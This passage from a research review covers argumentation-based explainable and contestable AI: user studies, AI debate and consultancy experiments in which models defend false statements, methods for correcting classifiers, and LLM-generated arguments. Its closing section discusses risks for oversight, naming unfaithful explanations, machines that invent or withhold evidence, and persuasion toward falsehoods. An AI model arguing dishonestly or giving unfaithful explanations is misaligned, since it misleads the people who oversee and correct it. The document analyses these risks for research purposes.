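| Group | People | Correct answers (of 4) | Satisfaction (of 5) |
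|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference in comprehension is very large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from dialogue itself. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 1 correct answer on average, yet the single-explanation group scored only 0.30. Their explanation, which the system computed from assumptions about what participants already knew, probably left out information needed to answer the questions or even pointed towards wrong answers. The dialogue group could obtain more information, and those who asked several questions may also have already been more motivated.

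A fairer comparison would give both groups the same information. The 2020 film study came close when it compared text and conversation formats. It found no difference in understanding, but it had few participants. Together the two studies suggest that dialogue helps when it lets people get information that a one-off explanation omits. Neither shows that arguing helps people understand more from the same information.

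The Roomie study also didn't test a full exchange. Participants picked questions from a list but couldn't make their own arguments, and their choices couldn't change the robot's conclusion.

### Debates with a known right answer

Evidence on whether people reach correct answers has to come from outside Toni's group. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of an AI model defended one statement each, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$).

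In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI model argued for one of the two statements while the person questioned it. The model defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, which was not a significant change.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and much of the improvement reflects a low starting point. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, small enough that chance could easily explain the difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy.

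The set-up also differs from an AX in that the person judges the debate but contributes no arguments. The debaters argue for the sides the experimenters assigned them, rather than for what their own reasoning supports, and they never change their position. Most importantly, there is a right answer, so Carro and colleagues can measure accuracy, whereas Rago and colleagues measure agreement.

Consultancy is closer in form to an AX, because one person deals with one machine. It also shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ. If the consultant defended the true statement half the time and persuaded everybody, every session would end in agreement, but accuracy would be 50%.

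Debate didn't reliably help AI judges either. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. This is relevant to the learning constant because a machine that takes in outside arguments can become less accurate.

People's confidence after a debate partly indicated whether they were correct. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of individual judgments were correct, rising to 74% among those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An AX discards this information when it reduces each agent's strength for $e$ to a stance.

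## Applying exchanges to real models and correcting them

Rago and colleagues take each side's framework as given, so anyone who applies their method to a real model and a real person has to build both frameworks first. The machine's framework also has to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model actually reaches its outputs.

### A framework for the machine

The most direct approach is to build the model as an argumentation framework. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) describe a film recommender built this way in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*. Its top argument is the overall verdict on a film. Arguments about acting, themes and writing affect that verdict, and arguments about particular actors affect the one about acting. The explanation uses the same structure that computes the score, so it always matches how the model reached that score.

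Another way is to translate an existing model into arguments. In a multi-layer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, one can treat each neuron as an argument and each connection as an attack or a support. The translation preserves the calculation, but the result is hard to argue about. One of the structures that Yin and colleagues use to imitate such a network has 65 arguments and 904 relations, with no description in words of what a given neuron stands for. A smaller abstraction is easier to read but may leave out something that affects the output.

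Developers can also train separate agents to imitate the model and let those agents argue. Free argumentative exchanges, discussed below, take this route.

### A framework for the person

Many people who couldn't give an argument a base score could still say which of two arguments matters more to them. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, turn these preferences into base scores. A person can rate two arguments as equal, prefer one, or strongly prefer one.

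Their example is a robot that feeds a patient and has to choose a slow or a fast pace. The patient cares most about safety: they are vulnerable to stress, and eating quickly carries a risk of swallowing problems. Arguments about feeling relaxed matter much less, and arguments about enjoyment, such as boredom, slightly less again. The method gives the top arguments a distance of 1, then adds 1 for each ordinary preference and 3 for each strong one. The three groups therefore have distances of 1, 4 and 5. If $d$ is an argument's distance, $D$ the largest distance, and $L$ and $H$ the lowest and highest scores allowed, the base score is

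$$L + (H - L) \cdot \frac{D - d}{D - 1}.$$

When scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, the safety arguments get 0.8, the relaxation arguments get $0.2 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.35$, and the enjoyment arguments get 0.2. The robot then chooses the slow pace, by 0.54 to 0.40. If every argument had a score of 0.5, the robot would narrowly choose the fast pace.

Those strengths come from a rule called the quadratic energy model, and a different rule can give a different result. Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of rankings and settings. The DF-QuAD rule and quadratic energy gave the same pace in 85% of cases when the base scores were centred on 0.5, and in 81% when they weren't. So a ranking alone doesn't determine a person's stance. The method also needs a list of arguments and relations to start from, and it can't add considerations the person hasn't mentioned.

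### Disagreeing about pineapple

In free argumentative exchanges (FAXs), agents can disagree about which arguments attack which. In Kori and colleagues' pizzeria example, each agent is positive about going if it gives going a strength of at least 0.6. The first agent knows that people highly recommend the place and starts at 0.75. The second knows that the pizza has pineapple on it, which it counts as an attack, and starts at 0.25.

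The first agent contributes the recommendation. Suppose the second accepts it as a support but remains negative. It then contributes the argument about pineapple. The first agent likes pineapple on pizza and records this argument as a support, so its strength can't fall and the conflict remains. If it had recorded an attack, its strength might have dropped below 0.6, and the two would have agreed not to go.

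The exchange framework is the same in both cases, with one support and one attack. A reader who sees only that framework can't tell that the agents failed to agree because they interpreted the pineapple differently. To explain the outcome, a system would also have to show how each agent recorded the argument.

### Two agents argue over an image

Kori and colleagues use FAXs to explain image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class such as "cat" or "dog". The explanandum is that the picture belongs to the class the classifier predicted. The method works as follows:

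1. The classifier turns the picture into internal features, which are lists of numbers. For each class, Kori and colleagues learn a "codebook" of typical feature patterns, and they train a second classifier to imitate the original using only these patterns.
2. They train one agent per class. Each agent has a private classifier that gives any set of features a score from 0 to 1.
3. For a given picture, the agent for the top class argues for the prediction. The agent for the second-placed class argues against it.
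4. The agents take turns and contribute one feature each time. The listener adds the feature to those it already has and recalculates its score for the explanandum. If the score falls, it records an attack, and otherwise a support.
5. The exchange stops when the agents agree or when new features are too similar to earlier ones.

Every feature bears directly on the explanandum, so neither agent uses one feature to attack or support another. This makes the explanation shallow in the sense criticized in the 2023 paper, even though two agents take turns producing it. Kori and colleagues hope to add hierarchies of concepts later, which would allow richer interactions.

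They tested the method on photographs of animal and human faces. The table shows results for DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, after normal training. GradCAM is an established method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output.

| Measure | Animal faces: FAX | Animal faces: GradCAM | Human faces: FAX | Human faces: GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
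| Correctness | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Consensus | 0.24 | – | 0.42 | – |

Completeness is the share of pictures for which the features in the exchange are enough to recover the original classifier's prediction. Correctness is the share of pictures for which the imitation, using the codebook patterns, gives the true label. Consensus is the share of exchanges in which the agents end up agreeing.

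The completeness scores are impressive, but they show only that the features are enough to recover the output. The classifier may not have relied on them. The correctness score for animal faces is also a reason for caution, because the original network labelled 96% of its test pictures correctly and the imitation 78%. If both were tested on the same pictures, they must have disagreed on at least 18% of them.

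The training rewards each agent for confidence in its own side, so low consensus isn't a failure here. Kori and colleagues treat high consensus as a warning that the features learned for one class contain information about another. When they switched 10% of the training labels at random, consensus rose to 0.44 for animal faces and 0.54 for human faces, which fits this reading. They also suggest that agents agree less about more uncertain networks, and they use untrained networks as the uncertain case. The evidence for that is mixed. The untrained network produced more consensus than the normally trained one in two of the four comparisons, which covered two network types and two datasets.

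Both agents are artificial, so no person takes part in the exchange. Their arguments are patches of an image with no description in words. Kori and colleagues would like domain experts to help give the features meanings, which a person would probably need before they could respond.

### Winning the argument without changing the model

If the two agents agree that a picture the classifier labelled "cat" shows a dog, the classifier will still label it "cat", because the exchange doesn't alter its weights. Likewise, an AX may change the machine's stance, but if the machine's private framework is only an abstraction of a model, the model doesn't change and will repeat the mistake.

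*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Toni's group, sets out what a system needs to close this gap. The system must be able to explain itself and to provide redress, which means revising its decision-making when a challenge succeeds. The challenger must be able to give grounds, and both sides need a way to interact. The motivation is partly legal, since the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

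Their example is a lender that uses three rules. An applicant who is employed and has had no career breaks counts as continuously employed. Continuously employed applicants get a loan, and all others are refused. Someone who has taken breaks can challenge the refusal itself, for instance with evidence that their employer encouraged the breaks for training. If they can see the rules, they can also challenge the reasoning, on the grounds that it penalises parental leave. A regulator could object to the definition of continuous employment without referring to any applicant. Redress might mean rewriting the first rule to allow breaks for training or parental leave, which would change the outcome for later applicants too.

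Rewriting a rule is easy, but making an equivalent change in a neural network is much harder. Leofante and colleagues point to FIND, a 2020 system by Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni for correcting text classifiers. It shows users word clouds for certain neurons, one per neuron. Users can disable neurons that respond to the wrong things, and further training then adjusts the model to work without them. This changes the model, but users switch neurons off rather than argue about them. Leofante and colleagues accept that a complete system combining explanation, grounds, interaction and redress would take considerable engineering.

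### Deciding how far to trust the correction

A system that accepts corrections also needs a policy for when the person and the machine contradict each other. The learning constant is a crude policy. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, use belief change theory, a branch of logic about how to revise a set of beliefs when new information arrives. They represent what is known about a classifier as two sets of rules, one for its outputs on known cases and one for general explanations of its behaviour, and they treat the person's feedback as another rule.

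Who should prevail depends on the setting:

- During development, a single developer is debugging the model, and the feedback overrides existing rules.
- During evaluation, a small group of users is refining the model, and the system may modify both the feedback and the existing rules.
- After deployment, feedback comes from a large number of users, and existing rules take priority. The system may accept only the part of the feedback that fits them.

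Rago and Martinez acknowledge a danger in partial acceptance. If a user proposes a rule for everyone and the system adopts it only for an ethnic minority, the correction introduces a bias that the user never proposed.

These revisions change the rules about the model but not the model itself, so the two can stop matching. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring how well each rule matches the model by taking the known cases that the rule covers and finding the share that the model classifies as the rule says. Suppose a lender accepts the rule that applicants whose breaks were for training should get a loan, but the model refused 15 of the 20 such applicants on record. The rule's score is then 0.25. Developers could take a low score as a sign that the model needs retraining, but Rago and Martinez don't say how to retrain it so that it follows the rule.

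### Adjusting weights to reach a wanted result

Yin and colleagues' 2025 paper offers a more direct form of correction. A person names the strength they think an argument should have, and an algorithm adjusts the framework's edge weights to produce it, leaving the base scores unchanged. An edge weight is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the strength passing along an attack or a support. This suits a user who agrees that the acting is excellent but doesn't care about acting. They can keep the argument's base score and reduce how much the argument influences the verdict.

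The algorithm has three steps:

1. Raise one edge weight by 0.00001, recompute the strength of the argument in question, and divide the change by 0.00001. This gives the strength's sensitivity to that weight. Do the same for every other weight.
2. Move all the weights towards the wanted result, in proportion to their sensitivities, keeping each between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat until the strength is within 0.01 of the target, or stop after 1,000 rounds.

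In the film example, the verdict has a strength of 0.827 and the user wants 0.3. Yin and colleagues introduce the problem with this example, but their own figures imply that no choice of weights can solve it. The supporting arguments, acting and themes, have strengths of only 0.168 and 0.125, and the attacking argument, writing, has 0.02. Even with zero weight on both supports and full weight on the attack, the verdict would still be about 0.78, because most of its strength comes from its base score. To reach 0.3, the user would have to change the base score or add a strong attacking argument.

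The algorithm reached the target strength in every test, sometimes after restarting from different weights. The tests used randomly generated frameworks, and the target was always halfway between the lowest and highest strengths that the weights could produce. The results therefore show that the search works when a solution exists, but they don't show how often users would want an attainable strength. Average running times were below 1.5 seconds for frameworks resembling recommender systems and at most 12.5 seconds for denser ones resembling neural networks. Yin and colleagues leave real applications and user studies to future work.

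The method also takes the desired strength as given, without requiring the grounds that Leofante and colleagues call for, so it would work as well for a loan applicant with a bad case as for one with a good case. This hardly matters for a personal film recommender, but in a model that serves many people, weights adjusted to satisfy one person could produce errors for others. Yin and colleagues propose a later version that tries to satisfy several such demands at once.

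### Language models that supply the arguments

Large language models can generate arguments, so people don't have to build a framework by hand. In the Argumentative LLMs of Freedman, Toni and others (2025), a language model produces arguments for and against a claim, and a separate program computes the claim's strength from the resulting quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). A user can change base scores or add arguments, and the verdict changes at once because the program recalculates it from the framework. But the language model remains unchanged, so it may produce the same bad argument next time.

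Vasileiou and colleagues extend this design in their 2026 proposal for human–AI decisions. Each argument would link to the text it came from, and people and systems would revise the framework together over several rounds. In their medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition well. A physician attacks the second reason by adding that the patient has a contraindication, which may reverse the recommendation.

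Under DF-QuAD, a correct objection can fail because the person attached it in the wrong place. Suppose a drug recommendation and its two supporting reasons all have base scores of 0.5, which gives the recommendation a final strength of 0.875. If a physician attacks the second reason with a contraindication whose base score is 1, that reason falls to 0, but the first still supports the drug, and the recommendation only falls to 0.75. If the physician uses the same contraindication to attack the recommendation directly, it falls to 0.375. An interface would need to help people attach their objections in the right place.

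In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would rank several hypotheses and show the evidence for and against each, instead of making a single recommendation. In a simplified medical illustration, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator follows at 0.31. A doctor could dispute the evidence, its weight or the ranking, and systems with different expertise could pool their arguments through exchanges like AXs. The aim is to stop people from fixating on the machine's answer, though a clear winner might have much the same effect as a recommendation. Both proposals are position papers, with no trials of the full systems they describe.

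### Risks for oversight

If the machine's framework is unfaithful, a person may approve a model for reasons it doesn't use, or correct a reason that didn't affect the output. Leofante and colleagues therefore make faithfulness a requirement for useful explanations. Models that are argumentative by design meet this requirement most easily. With Argumentative LLMs, however, faithfulness is guaranteed only for the step from arguments to verdict. The framework doesn't show why the language model produced those arguments and left out others.

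A real system might also argue dishonestly by breaking the rule that agents contribute only relations they hold. Rago and colleagues leave malicious agents to future work and cite a 2015 paper by Kontarinis and Toni on identifying malicious behaviour in debates. The source links that Vasileiou and colleagues propose would help a person catch invented evidence, but wouldn't reveal evidence the machine withheld.

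Even an honest machine can persuade someone of something false. Vasileiou and colleagues want systems to indicate which arguments rest on strong evidence and which are speculative, where different models disagree, and which premises a conclusion depends on most. This would help people decide when to resist, if the machine's estimates of its evidence are sound. A mistaken or self-interested person can also talk a credulous machine out of a correct output. Rago and Martinez's policy for deployed models guards against this by giving priority to what the system already holds, but it also makes it harder for people to correct a model that is wrong.
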